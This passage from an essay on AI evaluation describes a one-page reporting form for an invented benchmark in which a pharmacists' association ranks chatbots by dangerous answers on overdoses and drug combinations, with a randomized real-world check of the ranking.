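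The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network expects businesses and governments to need such evaluators when they assess how best to adopt AI. Because these decisions are about use, they require evidence about use as well as sound measurement.

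### A reporting form

A designer could put the main decisions on a single page. The form below is for an invented benchmark, in which a pharmacists' association compares 12 chatbots that its members might offer to customers.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Chatbots in a higher tier give fewer dangerous answers to customers who ask about overdoses or drug combinations. |
| Items | 600 questions that pharmacists wrote separately, half on each subject. There are no routine questions. |
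| Reference system | An open-weight chatbot, which the association stores and retests unchanged in every round. It failed 15% of the items. |
| Uncertainty | Three chatbots failed 5% to 7% of the items, six failed 14% to 17% and three failed 26% to 29%. Chatbots in the same tier are tied. The gaps between tiers are statistically clear even after a correction for comparing 66 pairs. |
| Severity weights | An answer that could kill counts ten times as much as one that could cause a short illness. The tiers stay the same for any weight from 1 to 30. |
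| Claims excluded | How many people come to harm, how the chatbots answer routine questions, how later versions behave, and whether any of them is safe enough to use. |
| Outcome check | For six months, pharmacies assign real questions on these subjects to the chatbots at random, about 200 to each. Pharmacists who don't know which chatbot replied check every answer before the customer sees it. The ranking passes if rho is at least 0.6 and no chatbot from the top tier finishes among the worst three. The association publishes the result either way. |

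Random assignment serves the same purpose here as comparing two cars in the same crash did in the road studies. The condition about the worst three protects against a single dangerous mistake, like the one with polystyrene in the fire tests. Before the trial, the association could also replay stored conversations, as OpenAI did, to find out cheaply whether the order is likely to hold.

The check covers only the claim in the first row. If the ranking fails the check, the association has to withdraw that claim and stop recommending chatbots by tier. Developers could still look for faults in their products using the questions those products failed.
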